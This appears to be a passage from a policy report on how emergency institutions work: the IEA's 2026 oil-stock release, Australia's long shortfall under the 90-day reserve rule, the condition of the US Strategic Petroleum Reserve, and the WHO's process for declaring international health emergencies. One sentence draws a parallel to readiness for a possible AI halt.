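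Birol called an extraordinary meeting of governments on 10 March, and the next day members agreed on the 400 mb release, more than twice the 2022 total. The IEA explained that exports through the strait had dropped to less than a tenth of their usual level and that producers in the region were having to shut down wells. Birol's diagnosis on 6 March was accurate but incomplete. The oil existed, but importers could not use it while it was stuck in the Gulf, and a transport problem was already becoming a production problem. American pressure also seems to have mattered. An EU diplomat quoted by IENE said mainly the United States wanted the release.

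Japanese Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi announced that her country would "act first" and start releasing oil as early as 16 March, without waiting for the IEA's formal approval. Japan would contribute around 80 million barrels. Four days after the decision, the IEA (2026) reported that members in Asia and Oceania planned to make oil available immediately, while those in the Americas and Europe would start at the end of March, about a month after the war began.

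The contributions that the IEA (2026) listed later in March add up to 426 mb. The United States promised 172.2 mb, or 40 per cent of the total, followed by Japan with 79.8 mb, Canada with 23.6 mb, South Korea with 22.5 mb and Germany with 19.5 mb. Public stocks would supply 280 mb. Another 119 mb would come from stocks that companies hold under government obligation, the method that had worked poorly in Europe in 2011. The remaining 28 mb would come from extra production in Canada and Mexico rather than storage.

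### How far 400 million barrels goes

At the strait's normal flow of about 20 mb/d, 400 mb equals 20 days of traffic, but members could not have released their oil nearly that fast. Even a release of 100 mb in the first month, the example in IENE, averages only 3.3 mb/d.

Actual deliveries were slower still. Members had delivered about 290 mb by 21 July, according to Xinhua's *IEA warns of rising energy security risks amid Middle East tensions* (2026), an average of 2.2 mb/d since the decision. Over the next ten weeks they delivered only about 35 mb more, or 0.5 mb/d, bringing the total to 325 mb, according to Xinhua's *325 mln barrels of oil released from strategic reserves* (2026). By 15 October, seven months after the decision, the total was about 330 mb, an average of 1.5 mb/d, which is less than a tenth of the strait's normal flow.

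The gap that members had to fill was smaller than the normal flow, because Gulf producers found other routes and exports later recovered. World supply from March to September averaged 8 mb/d less than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Global oil market expected to return to surplus in Q4* (2026). Emergency oil replaced just under a fifth of that loss. Lower consumption offset more of it, with world demand 5 mb/d below the previous year's level in the second quarter and 3.8 mb/d below it in the third.

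The release looks larger when compared with the fall in the world's oil stocks. Observed stocks, on land and at sea, fell by 462 mb between the start of the war and the end of October, according to *国际能源署预计第四季度全球石油供应转向过剩* (崔, 2026), a Chinese-language report on the agency's figures. Emergency deliveries of 330 mb are equivalent to about 70 per cent of that. Without them, companies would have had to run down their own stocks much further, or consumers would have had to use less.

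Deliveries drew political attention again in the autumn. Brent rose above $100 a barrel on 9 September for the first time since 24 July (Munroe and Mukherjee, 2026, *Brent crude rises above $100 a barrel as Middle East conflict intensifies*). Diesel was especially scarce because wars in Iran and Ukraine had damaged refineries. President Trump threatened to ban American diesel exports unless other G7 countries put more diesel on the market, and on 2 October G7 leaders agreed to release up to 100 mb of diesel and other oil over four months. The faster IEA releases announced five days later also came to about 100 mb.

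*IEA to accelerate oil reserve release* (Abnett and Hansen, 2026) reported that some analysts and governments doubted this amounted to 100 mb of new oil. *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels* (Xinhua, 2026) reported the Governing Board's statement on 15 October that the eventual total would exceed the original 400 mb, because some countries had released more than they first pledged or intended to. But the 330 mb delivered and the 100 mb still to come make 430 mb, only 4 mb more than the 426 mb countries had already listed in March, which supports the doubts. In October, members mainly agreed to release the oil faster, and they promised to release more than 20 mb of diesel as soon as possible.

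The mix of fuels was a weakness in 2011 too, when Europe lacked light crude but its governments mainly made refined products available. In 2026 about 70 per cent of the pledges were crude, but by the summer refined products were scarcer. Each government chooses what to release, which makes agreement easier but leaves nobody responsible for matching the overall mix to the shortage. Members adjusted in October 2026 by giving priority to diesel.

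By then the crude market was recovering. Supply exceeded demand in October for the first time since the war began, but the agency still called faster diesel releases a "critical bridge" until refineries caught up. Gulf exports stayed above 80 per cent of pre-war levels in November. But Brent was trading at about $95 on 2 December, after mines struck tankers in the strait (Pan, 2026, *Oil extends rally as attacks on Gulf shipping mount*).

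### Did the releases lower prices?

Price movements on the day of an announcement are weak evidence either way. Brent fell by 6 per cent in 2011, while oil rose by nearly 4 per cent on 11 March 2026, after a pledge almost seven times as large. Unlike in 2011, ships were coming under attack in the strait on the day of the decision, and traders had expected a release. Gary Ross, a veteran oil analyst, told Reuters that the 2026 announcement was already "priced in". If so, some of the effect came before 11 March, and comparing prices before and after that date would miss it.

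Estimates of whether the 2011 release lowered or raised prices differ, and most are analysts' judgements rather than measurements. Olivier Jakob of the consultancy Petromatrix and Edward Morse of Citigroup both thought that prices would have been higher without the release. Analysts at the investment firm PIMCO argued that a temporary release could push prices up, because traders might conclude that OPEC had too little spare capacity to cover a loss of supply. Traders also know that governments will probably buy the oil back. Clayton finds some support for the concern that a release can raise prices. A week after the announcement, oil for delivery after January 2012 cost more than it had before, though good economic news that also lifted other prices may explain part of the rise.

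Other countries can also cancel out a release. Saudi Arabia could cut its production by the same amount, or China could buy the extra oil for its reserve. The IEA contacted Chinese officials before the 2011 announcement, and China publicly supported the release, but China does not publish regular figures that would show whether it slowed its purchases. Saudi Arabia raised its output that summer to the highest level in more than three decades, which helped lower prices and makes it even harder to isolate the effect of the IEA's 60 million barrels.

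The agency's main reply to sceptics is that a release is also meant to prevent panic. Its staff argued in the 1980s that releasing stocks reassures buyers that other supplies exist, and that just knowing about the stocks could calm the market. This reasoning is sound but incomplete. Companies that fear a shortage buy extra oil and store it, which leaves less for everyone else and helps create the shortage they feared. A credible offer of emergency oil can stop this even if few companies buy any. Peter Huggins, a senior IEA official during the Gulf War, therefore argued that the amount governments offered in 1991 mattered more than the amount they delivered.

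Almost any result can fit this account, because sales can be read as evidence that companies needed the oil, and unsold oil as evidence that the offer reassured them. The agency has also described its aims differently over the years. In 1991 Steeg denied any intention of influencing prices. In 2011 the agency defended its release as protection against a damaging price surge, but objected to critics judging it by specific price levels. In mid-March 2026, with Brent above $100, Birol said the release had helped restrain the rise in prices, according to the news report *Oil Prices*.

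The claim about panic can be partly tested. It implies that a release should make buyers less anxious to secure oil at once. In 2011 it appears to have done so, because the premium for immediate delivery vanished. The claim also implies that a release should work less well when traders doubt that more oil will follow. In the summer of 2011, officials leaked to reporters that Germany and Italy opposed a second release. Oil prices jumped on the day the news came out, and some commentators blamed the leak. In 2026 members were more united and still had large stocks, yet diesel prices reached record highs in many markets after members had delivered about 325 mb. By then buyers faced a physical shortage of diesel, which reassurance could do little to relieve.

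## Do governments keep the oil reserves they promised, and save them for emergencies?

Almost every IEA member holds the emergency oil it promised. In March 2026 the one exception was Australia, which had been short for about fourteen years. Governments have been less strict about saving the oil for emergencies. By the end of 2025 the United States, which contributes most to joint releases, had sold about 169 million barrels because Congress wanted the money, about a third of all the oil it had ever released from its reserve. These sales broke no IEA rule and did not stop the United States from joining the 2026 release, but they left less oil for the next crisis.

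### How the 90-day obligation works

Each member must hold oil equal to at least 90 days of its average net imports (imports minus exports) in the previous year:

days of cover = oil stocks that count ÷ average daily net imports in the previous year

In December 2014 Australia had oil stocks equivalent to 4.275 million tonnes of crude, or 52 days of net imports, according to an Australian parliamentary committee report. Ninety days of net imports would have been 7.4 million tonnes, so the country was short by about 3.1 million tonnes, or some 23 million barrels. Its stocks would have covered only 34 days of consumption, which was higher than net imports because Australia also produced some oil of its own.

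Because the formula divides stocks by imports, a country whose stocks haven't shrunk can still drop below 90 days if it produces less oil and imports more. A crisis can also reduce the amount a country must hold. A country that imports 1 million barrels a day must hold 90 million barrels, but if a blockade cuts its imports to 0.8 million barrels a day for a year, it will then have to hold only 72 million.

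Members have a lot of freedom over what they count. The IEA accepts crude oil and refined products, emergency reserves and ordinary commercial stocks, and even oil held in another country if the two governments have agreed to guarantee access in a crisis. Companies need part of their commercial stock to keep pipelines full and refineries running, so a country that reports 90 days of oil usually has less than that to sell.

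Governments hold the oil in three main ways. The United States, New Zealand and the Czech Republic own theirs outright. Germany, Ireland, Hungary and four other members use a separate stockholding agency set up by the state or the oil industry. Australia, Britain, Sweden and several others require companies such as importers and refiners to keep a minimum amount. Many countries mix these methods. Japan and South Korea combine company obligations with government oil, while France and Italy combine them with an agency. Relying on companies costs the treasury least but gives the government least control, as the 2011 release showed.

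Net exporters, including Canada, Mexico, Norway and the United States, are exempt from the 90-day rule because they have no net imports to cover. The United States became a net exporter of petroleum in 2020 and will remain exempt for the foreseeable future, according to *Energy Security* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress. A net exporter can in principle keep its own oil at home in an emergency. But the exemption means that the United States has no duty under the rule to hold any oil, even though it has the largest share of any collective action, currently just over 40 per cent.

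### Australia's long shortfall

As a group, IEA members have comfortably kept their promise to hold oil stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports, and many hold far more. In March 2026 their governments had more than 1.2 billion barrels in public emergency stocks, not counting company stocks. Seven months into the largest release in the agency's history, they still had about 1.1 billion, according to *The IEA wants to empty its oil reserves faster* (Occhino, 2026). But SBS's *The 90-day question looming over Australia's fuel price pain* described Australia as the only one of the 32 members below 90 days.

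*Liquid fuel security* (Laidlaw 2020) explains that Australia at first did not have to hold reserves because it was a net exporter when it joined the agency in 1979. Its oil production peaked in 2000 at about 800,000 barrels a day and had fallen to 220,000 by 2025. Six of its eight refineries closed, mostly because newer Asian plants could supply fuel more cheaply. Net imports grew, but Australia had no public stockpile and relied on the stocks oil companies held for their own business.

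*Australia's liquid fuel security* (Smith, 2026), a Parliamentary Library briefing, dates the breach to February 2012. But IEA data in another report from the Parliament of Australia show that cover was already down to 88 days in January 2010 and 83 in January 2012, before it fell to 60 in January 2014. *2 Fifths of FA*, a blog post by markostwald that quotes official statistics, puts cover back at 90 days in July 2010, so Australia seems to have stayed close to 90 days for a time before dropping well below it.

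In 2016 the Australian government gave the IEA a plan to comply fully by 2026. It would first buy "tickets", contracts that reserve the right to buy oil that somebody else is storing, usually abroad. From 2020 it would build up the remaining stocks. The first stage included up to 400,000 tonnes of tickets a year, about five days of cover at the 2014 rate of imports. By January 2020 tickets supplied three of Australia's 55 days of cover. That April, with oil prices at pandemic lows, the government announced that it would spend A$94 million on crude and store it in the American reserve. Outside estimates of how much this would buy ranged from 2.7 million to more than 5 million barrels, or roughly four to eight days of cover.

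Laidlaw doubts that oil held in the United States would do much for Australia's own security, because it would take time to ship and Australian refineries might struggle to process it. That criticism is fair if the purpose is to keep Australian trucks running. But the IEA rule is also meant to give members oil to release together, and a barrel sold on the American Gulf coast adds as much to world supply as one sold in Sydney.

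A 2021 law made Australian refiners and importers hold minimum stocks, and in 2024 the government raised the minimum for diesel from 20 to 32 days. Meeting this minimum does not satisfy the IEA, because it is measured in days of consumption rather than days of net imports. Australia had promised to comply with the IEA's requirement in 2026. In February of that year, its stocks equalled 49 days of net imports, according to markostwald. That was three days fewer than in December 2014.

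When members agreed to release oil the following month, the Australian government relaxed the domestic minimum and made a fifth of the petrol and diesel reserves available to relieve local shortages, particularly in rural areas. That was about six days of petrol and five of diesel. A release at home can help other importers if the country then buys less from abroad, but Australia was also underwriting extra cargoes of imported fuel.

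### Did the shortfall matter?

Australian industry groups had long argued that missing the 90-day target did not increase the risk of shortages. The Australian Institute of Petroleum's *Liquid Fuels Stockholdings in Australia and the IEA Obligation* says companies can easily divert tankers at sea between Australian ports. The IEA's count leaves out oil at sea, which the Australian Trucking Association put at more than a quarter of the stocks that Australian companies own and control. This is a reasonable complaint about the formula, but including that oil would have raised the late 2014 total only from 52 days to about 70, still short of the target.

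The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, published a blunter argument that complying would cost Australia far more than it gained. In March 2026 the energy minister, Chris Bowen, estimated that building the necessary infrastructure would cost A$20 billion over four years. Previous governments had preferred to buy fuel from many countries and keep a moderate amount onshore, which was much cheaper in normal times.

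The 2026 crisis partly supports that choice. Fuel kept arriving, and Tony Wood of the Grattan Institute, another think tank, told SBS in March that the country was not running out. By 31 October diesel stocks had risen to 34 days of consumption, according to Xinhua's *Australia's diesel stocks rise to 34 days amid global supply disruptions* (2026). But there were local shortages, as The Express Tribune's *Australia commits $7 billion to boost fuel stockpiles, create government reserve* reported, and the government set up an A$7.5 billion facility to secure shipments of fuel and fertiliser. A larger national reserve might not have prevented the local shortages, because the 90-day rule covers only the total, not where the oil is, but it would have given the government more time before it had to start guaranteeing cargoes.

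The government has since decided to keep more oil onshore. The Australian Government's *Fuel supply and security*, part of the 2026–27 budget, sets out a A$14.8 billion package that includes the cargo facility. The package also provides A$3.2 billion for the country's first government-controlled fuel reserve, of about a billion litres of diesel and jet fuel, and adds ten days to the minimum that companies must hold. Together these should bring diesel and jet fuel stocks to 50 days of consumption. The government later opened a consultation on how the reserve and the higher minimum should work, according to the Australian Government's *Building Australia's fuel security with strategic fuel reserves*.

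Even reserves equal to 50 days of consumption would probably not meet the IEA's requirement of 90 days of net imports, which is about 59 days of consumption at the 2014 ratio between the two measures. Wood thinks it "seems silly" to belong to an agreement and not comply with it, and suggests that Australia renegotiate the terms.

### Enforcement by embarrassment, and by law

The IEA can do little to a member that holds less oil than it promised. Other members review each country's stockholding system every five years and make recommendations. The 2018 review of Australia commended the government's plan to comply by 2026, but the government failed to carry it out. The agency enforces no penalties, though the Lowy Institute article suggests that Australia could have to compensate other members if its breach damaged their economies.

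The treaty's one built-in sanction, which denies a country extra oil to make up for missing reserves, applies only when the Emergency Sharing System is active, so it has never affected Australia. The only other pressure is publicity, because the figures are public and a breach is hard to hide. When Angus Taylor, then the energy minister, said that Australia had close to 90 days of fuel, AAP FactCheck could compare this with the IEA's figure of 58 days for June 2019, the lowest of the 30 members at the time. In April 2026 Taylor, by then in opposition, promised to double the domestic minimum to 60 days. Embarrassment kept the issue in Australian politics, but only a war led the government to create its own reserve.

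A 2009 directive sets a stricter rule for European Union countries, which must hold 90 days of net imports or 61 days of consumption, whichever is greater. The import figure is greater for countries whose net imports exceed about two-thirds of their consumption (61 ÷ 90 = 0.68). Below that level the consumption figure applies, so even a net exporter has to hold oil. At least a third of the stocks must be specific refined products, whereas the IEA lets each country choose its own mix.

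The European Commission can also take a government that breaks the directive to the EU's Court of Justice, which can eventually impose fines. It is hard to say how much difference this makes, because IEA members outside the EU, including Japan and South Korea, hold the required stocks without that threat. Both import most of their crude from the Middle East, so they have strong reasons to keep large reserves anyway. Australia's governments thought the stocks cost too much, and the IEA had no way to change their minds. A duty to stay ready for an AI halt would face the same problem in any country whose government expected never to want a halt.

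### Selling the American reserve

Congress created the Strategic Petroleum Reserve in 1975 and set an initial target of 500 mb. The government stores the crude in salt caverns in Texas and Louisiana. The reserve reached the target in the 1980s and peaked at almost 727 mb in 2010. Until 2017 the government rarely touched it. Of the more than 500 mb released between 1985 and 2025, nearly 70 per cent left the caverns after 2013. GAO gives these figures for the largest uses:

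| Use | When | Oil released |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency releases coordinated with other IEA members | 1991, 2005, 2011, 2022 | 238.9 mb |
| Sales that Congress ordered to pay for other federal priorities | 2017–23 | 119.1 mb |
| Sales that Congress ordered to renovate the reserve | 2017–23 | 21.8 mb |
| Sales to close one storage site and reduce the federal deficit | 1990s | 28.1 mb |

Most of the rest went to refiners and other companies through exchanges, in which a company borrows crude and later returns it with extra oil as a premium. The Department of Energy, which runs the reserve, has made more than a dozen exchanges after hurricanes, pipeline failures and similar domestic problems. In 2022, for example, it lent 1.8 mb when a leak shut the Keystone pipeline. In 2020 it did the reverse, storing 32 mb for companies that had too much oil during the pandemic and returning 29.5 mb the next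 year. The American contribution to the 2026 release also consists of exchanges, so companies should eventually return that oil.

The sales to raise money are harder to defend as emergency policy, and they continued during an emergency. In 2022, while releasing 180 mb because of the war in Ukraine, the department sold another 38 mb on Congress's orders. Congress then cancelled 140 mb of future sales, but it also took back $10.4 billion from the emergency sales that could have paid for new oil. As of May 2026, the law still required the department to sell 92.6 mb by 2031.

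The 2022 release shows how easily responding to an emergency can turn into managing prices. The two collective actions that year came to 182.7 mb for all members, and the United States alone released 180 mb, so much of the American oil must have gone beyond its share. GAO describes the release as a response to "crude oil price disruptions", while the IEA says its emergency system is "not a tool for price intervention". But the agency also lets members use their stocks for domestic crises, as long as they inform it, and the United States had no 90-day obligation.

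### Is it wrong to use an emergency reserve in normal times?

There is a reasonable case for all of these uses. American net imports had been falling for years when Congress ordered the sales that began in 2017, so the country seemed to need a smaller reserve. The main danger for an exporter is now high prices rather than refineries running out of oil, because American fuel prices follow the world market, and GAO accepts that limiting price shocks is part of the reserve's modern purpose. Exchanges relieve local shortages at little cost, since borrowers return the oil with a premium. Regular use can also help with maintenance by revealing faults. Experts at Sandia National Laboratories, which monitors the caverns, told GAO that the large 2022 release had improved the shape of some of them.

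The first argument against is that the reserve is hard to refill. Its designers gave priority to speed in an emergency, so it can release oil about six times as fast as it can take it in. Refilling is also expensive and easy to postpone. Before the 2026 release, the department estimated that it would need about $20 billion to buy the 250 mb needed to fill the reserve. Congress gave it $171 million, enough for about 2 mb. NTUF, the research arm of an American taxpayers' group, complained in 2021 that Congress was using the reserve as a "piggy bank", selling oil to offset unrelated spending without discussing how large the reserve should be.

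The sales Congress has ordered since 2017 removed about 141 mb from the reserve, which entered 2026 with 413 mb. By October it had fallen to about 284 mb and was heading for roughly 243 mb once the United States had delivered its full contribution, according to Occhino. That would be below the 252 mb at which the law stops the president from ordering limited drawdowns, the smaller kind of emergency sale. Without the sales Congress ordered, and all else equal, about 384 mb would remain instead of 243 mb. *US emergency oil stockpile plunges to lows not seen since 1982* (Egan, 2026) reported that on 2 December the reserve was near its lowest level since 1982.

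The United States could still promise 172 million barrels in 2026 despite the sales, so their effects will be felt by whoever has to deal with the next disruption. Such sales are tempting because the revenue arrives in the current budget, while the missing oil may not matter for years.

### An ageing reserve with no target size

The United States also could not quickly deliver all the oil in its caverns. The designers intended the reserve to supply 4.4 mb/d for up to 90 days. By December 2025 the department estimated that it could supply only 2.7 mb/d, 61 per cent of the design rate. Construction had closed one of the four sites, and more than a quarter of the oil was unavailable. The reserve could take in new oil at only 0.44 mb/d, 56 per cent of the intended rate. At that rate, filling it from 243 mb to its practical maximum of 680 mb would take about two years and nine months of uninterrupted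 pumping.

Much of the equipment is old, and officials told GAO that they were holding the system together with "Band-Aids". GAO counted 16 major equipment failures since 2013. In May 2024 a well in Texas ruptured without warning, and the reserve may have lost as much as 400,000 barrels. At one site most caverns have only a single well, so if it fails, nobody can reach the oil until workers drill another. Some of the crude also gives off toxic and flammable gases as it warms, which limits deliveries in hot weather.

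In 2015 the department began planning a renovation to fix this, which it hoped to finish by 2024. It later capped the budget at $1.4 billion, and it now expects to complete a much smaller version in 2028, at three sites instead of four. The backlog of other major repairs has grown to about $230 million, and the offices that manage the reserve have lost about a quarter of their 120 staff positions since January 2025.

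None of this has yet caused the reserve to fail. GAO found that the department had met every order to release oil over the previous decade, in full and on time. But the largest test so far, in 2022, required only about 1 mb/d, less than a quarter of the design rate, and the department never formally studied what it had learned. The 2026 release has been slower still. The reserve fell from 413 mb to 284 mb between late March, when deliveries began, and early October, an average of about 0.7 mb/d and well within the pumps' capacity. The record is therefore little evidence of how the reserve would perform if a president needed oil at full speed.

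Nobody has decided how large the reserve should be, either. Congress has not replaced its 1975 target, and the Department of Energy last completed a long-term review in 2016. In 2018 GAO urged Congress to set a target. One bill would have required a review of the options, but it died in committee, and by February 2026 no similar bill had followed. As a result, the government is pursuing two opposite policies. The Trump administration wants to fill the reserve to capacity, while existing law requires the department to sell almost 93 million barrels.

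A target would be hard to calculate because it would have to balance the damage from rare disruptions against the yearly cost of storing oil. GAO called this extremely difficult as early as 1979. Without a target, the department cannot tell whether it is selling surplus oil or oil the country needs in reserve, and it has no firm basis for deciding which pumps and wells to replace. The department told GAO that it plans to ask an advisory council to study how large the reserve should be. It is also drafting recommendations for statutory triggers that would govern when the United States releases its oil.

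## How does the WHO declare an international emergency, and what follows?

The WHO has declared nine public health emergencies of international concern (PHEICs) since 2009, each between 12 days and almost a year after the first report. Each declaration comes with advice that no government has to follow. This probably helps explain why the WHO has declared emergencies repeatedly, while IEA members have never activated oil sharing, which would bind them. It also means declarations have often changed less than the WHO hoped.

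### From SARS to the 2005 rules

The 1969 version of the regulations applied to only six diseases, and later amendments cut the list to cholera, yellow fever and plague, according to PAHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), a notice from the WHO's regional office for the Americas. In 1995 member states asked for a thorough revision, but the work went slowly.

SARS, a new and often fatal respiratory disease, appeared in southern China in November 2002. International rules did not require China to report it, because it was not on their list of notifiable diseases. The WHO heard rumours in February 2003, asked the Chinese government about them, and learned of 305 cases. Later that month an infected doctor stayed at a Hong Kong hotel, and other guests carried the virus to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada. The WHO issued a global alert in March and then advised travellers to postpone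 trips to the worst-affected places, although no rule clearly gave it the power to do so. SARS infected about 8,100 people and killed 774 before health workers stopped it in July.

Governments concluded that the rules had to cover diseases not yet identified and let the WHO use information from sources other than the affected government. They adopted the new regulations in May 2005, less than two years after the outbreak ended, and the rules took effect in 2007. Governments could act this quickly in large part because a revision was already under way. This fits the Chatham House argument that a crisis is more likely to speed up existing work than to create something new.

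### How a declaration works

The process normally starts in the country where the outbreak is. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) contains the current text. National officials have 48 hours to assess an urgent report. Smallpox, SARS, polio caused by wild virus and human influenza of a new subtype are always notifiable. For other events, officials use four questions in Annex 2 of the regulations:

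- Is the public health impact serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of international restrictions on travel or trade?

If the answer to any two is yes, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of its assessment, through the national office that must be reachable at all hours. Suppose four health workers at one hospital die of an unknown illness within days. Cases among health staff point to a serious impact, and the unknown cause makes the event unusual, so the government must notify the WHO even if no laboratory has identified the disease.

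The WHO can also act on unofficial reports, such as news stories or messages from doctors, but it must first ask the country concerned to verify them. The country has 24 hours to send an initial reply and whatever information it has. The WHO then offers to help assess the risk. It cannot send investigators without the government's consent. If the government refuses help and the danger is great enough, the WHO should share what it knows with other countries.

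A notification is only a warning that an event might become a PHEIC. To declare one, the Director-General must find that the event is extraordinary, that it threatens other countries through the spread of disease, and that it may require a coordinated international response. The Director-General first consults the affected country. If they agree that the event is an emergency, the Director-General asks the Emergency Committee, a group of experts chosen for that event, which measures to recommend. If they still disagree after 48 hours, the committee also advises on whether the event is an emergency. The affected country may present its case to the committee but cannot postpone the meeting or veto the result, and the Director-General makes the final decision.

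The Director-General then issues temporary recommendations, which the regulations define as "non-binding advice" and which expire after three months unless renewed. A government may go further than the WHO recommends if it bases its measures on scientific principles and does not restrict traffic more than reasonable alternatives would. If it turns travellers or goods away, or delays them for more than 24 hours, it must inform the WHO within 48 hours and explain why. The WHO may ask it to reconsider but cannot force it to.

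### Nine declarations

The table counts from the first report to the WHO where there is a clear one, and otherwise from the event named.

| Emergency | Starting point | Declared | Days | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | Mexico's report, 12 April 2009 | 25 April 2009 | 13 | August 2010 |
| Polio | No single event | 5 May 2014 | – | Still in force in 2025 |
| Ebola, West Africa | Guinea's notification, 23 March 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 138 | March 2016 |
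| Zika | Brazil's report of birth defects, 30 October 2015 | 1 February 2016 | 94 | November 2016 |
| Ebola, eastern Congo | Congo's announcement, 1 August 2018 | 17 July 2019 | 350 | June 2020 |
| COVID-19 | Report from Wuhan, 31 December 2019 | 30 January 2020 | 30 | May 2023 |
| Mpox, worldwide | Britain's notification, 7 May 2022 | 23 July 2022 | 77 | May 2023 |
| Mpox, central Africa | WHO notice on Congo, 23 November 2023 | 14 August 2024 | 265 | September 2025 |
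| Ebola, Congo and Uganda | Alert to the WHO, 5 May 2026 | 17 May 2026 | 12 | Still in force |

The median delay for the eight emergencies with a starting date is about 12 weeks. The three longest delays were all for epidemics in Africa. In eastern Congo, the committee advised against a declaration three times and supported one only after the virus had reached Goma, a large city on the Rwandan border. Committees have tended to wait until the risk to other countries was hard to deny, although the definition requires only that risk, not actual spread.

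The list also leaves out events that the WHO considered but did not declare emergencies. Its committee on MERS, a coronavirus related to SARS, met ten times between 2013 and 2015 and never recommended a declaration, even after a single traveller started an outbreak of 186 cases in South Korea. Whether that was a failure depends on how one interprets "extraordinary", since MERS spread mostly in hospitals and health workers contained each outbreak. The WHO's criteria leave far more room for judgement than the IEA's 7 per cent threshold, which also leaves some.

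### West Africa, 2014: a late alarm

Guinea notified the WHO of an Ebola outbreak in March 2014, about three months after the first known death. The virus soon crossed into Liberia and Sierra Leone. In June the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières warned that the epidemic was out of control, but the WHO did not convene an Emergency Committee until August. By the time Director-General Margaret Chan declared an emergency on 8 August, the affected countries had reported 1,711 cases and 932 deaths.

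Officials had discussed a declaration much earlier. In June, senior staff worried that it could anger the affected governments, damage their economies and disrupt the pilgrimage to Mecca, according to internal documents that the Associated Press obtained in 2015. An independent panel under Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam in Britain, concluded in 2015 that the delay was significant and unjustifiable. It also thought the WHO needed an intermediate level of alert to raise concern before a situation justified a full emergency.

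The large international response took another six weeks. In mid-September the United States announced that it would send troops to Liberia, and the UN Security Council called the epidemic a threat to peace. By then, reported cases had roughly tripled since the declaration. US government modellers warned that month that cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone could reach 1.4 million by January without further action or changes in behaviour. The true figure was far lower. The whole epidemic infected more than 28,600 people and killed over 11,300. But people had also changed how they cared for the sick and buried the dead, so the difference does not show how much foreign help achieved, let alone the declaration.

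### COVID-19: a split committee and a lost month

On 31 December 2019 the WHO's office in China found a public notice about unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan. It asked the government to verify the notice the next day and received an answer on 3 January, after the 24 hours the regulations allow. China publicly confirmed on 20 January that the virus was spreading between people.

The Emergency Committee met on 22 and 23 January and split almost evenly. According to its published statement, several members thought it too early for a declaration because the choice was restrictive and binary. The committee suggested that the WHO consider an intermediate level of alert, which the Stocking panel had proposed more than four years earlier. Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus waited until the committee met again on 30 January and supported a declaration. He declared the emergency that day, when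 there were 98 known cases outside China.

The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, led by former New Zealand prime minister Helen Clark and former Liberian president Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, reported on these events in 2021. It thought the WHO could have declared the emergency on 22 January, eight days earlier than it did. But it was much more critical of what followed, describing February 2020 as a lost month in which most governments waited to see what would happen instead of trying to contain the virus.

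Many governments took strong measures only in March, around the time Tedros began to call COVID-19 a pandemic. That word then had no legal meaning under the regulations, so some reformers concluded that the WHO's formal emergency declaration was too obscure and that it needed a more noticeable one. The timing is weak evidence for this, because Italy's hospitals were filling up in the same weeks and ministers elsewhere could see on television what might happen to their own hospitals.

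### May 2026: a declaration before the committee met

Tedros came to depend less on the committee. In July 2022 he declared an emergency over mpox although nine committee members opposed it and six supported it, and in May 2026 he did not wait for the committee.

The new emergency was an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a rare cause of Ebola disease, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The first suspected patient fell ill on 25 April, according to a WHO outbreak notice (2026). Early samples from Bunia, a city in the north-east, went to a laboratory that tested for the more common Zaire species. When the results came back negative, local authorities assumed the disease was not Ebola (WZID, *Congo reports sharp rise in Ebola cases*). Only two laboratories in the country could detect Bundibugyo virus, one in Kinshasa, more than 1,000 kilometres away, and the other in rebel-held territory.

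The WHO received an alert on 5 May about an unknown illness with high mortality, which had killed four health workers in four days (WHO's *Ebola Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak* (2026) gives the date). Laboratory confirmation followed on 14 May. Tedros declared the emergency three days later, when Congo had eight confirmed cases and 246 suspected ones, and Uganda had two confirmed cases with no apparent link to each other. The formal determination, WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), gives reasons that include the lack of any approved vaccine or treatment and the fact that eight of the first 13 samples were positive, which suggested a much larger outbreak than had been detected.

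Tedros told reporters that no Director-General had previously declared a PHEIC before convening a committee, and that he had first consulted both countries' health ministers (WHO (2026)). If the affected country agrees that there is an emergency, one paragraph of the regulations requires the committee's views only on the recommendations, but another lists the committee's advice among the things that the Director-General must consider when deciding. The committee met on 19 May and agreed with him, and he issued temporary recommendations on 22 May, according to WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). Declaring the emergency before the committee met therefore saved only two days, though it also removed the risk of a divided committee like the one in January 2020.

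Uganda soon controlled its outbreak, which had 20 confirmed cases, 15 of them from Congo, and two deaths. The WHO declared it over on 27 August (Xinhua's *WHO, Africa CDC declare end of Ebola outbreak in Uganda* (2026)). In Congo the epidemic kept growing, and in August the committee called its rapid growth "of grave concern" (WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026)). By 17 November Congo had 11,613 confirmed cases across eight provinces, and the virus had also reached Kenya and Nigeria, where no new cases had appeared since early November (WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026)). Tedros extended the emergency on 18 November. By 24 November Congo had more than 12,000 cases and 5,900 deaths (Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026)), which made this the second-largest Ebola epidemic, after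 the West African one.

The WHO declared this emergency 126 days faster than the one in West Africa, but this was not enough to stop the disease. Armed conflict in Ituri, the province where the outbreak began, kept response teams from reaching patients. On 21 May health workers were following up only 21 per cent of listed contacts there. Six months later the WHO still described insecurity as the greatest obstacle, and more than 60 per cent of recent deaths had occurred outside treatment centres. The early declaration may have prevented something worse, and it gave Congo's neighbours time to prepare. But the response also needed safe roads, nearby laboratories and public trust, which a declaration could not provide.

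### Travel bans and the fear of reporting

In May 2026 the WHO advised countries not to close their borders or restrict travel and trade. It argued that closures push people towards unmonitored crossings, hurt local economies and delay supplies for the response. Within days the United States barred foreign travellers from Congo, Uganda and South Sudan, and Canada suspended immigration documents for residents of the same countries for 90 days, citing the football World Cup, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *A Lesson Not Learned* (2026). The WHO's notices at the time listed no cases in South Sudan. The American ban relied on Title 42, a 1944 public health law that the government had used only once before in modern times, during COVID-19 (The Guardian Nigeria's *U.S. bans foreign travellers from Ebola-impacted nations*).

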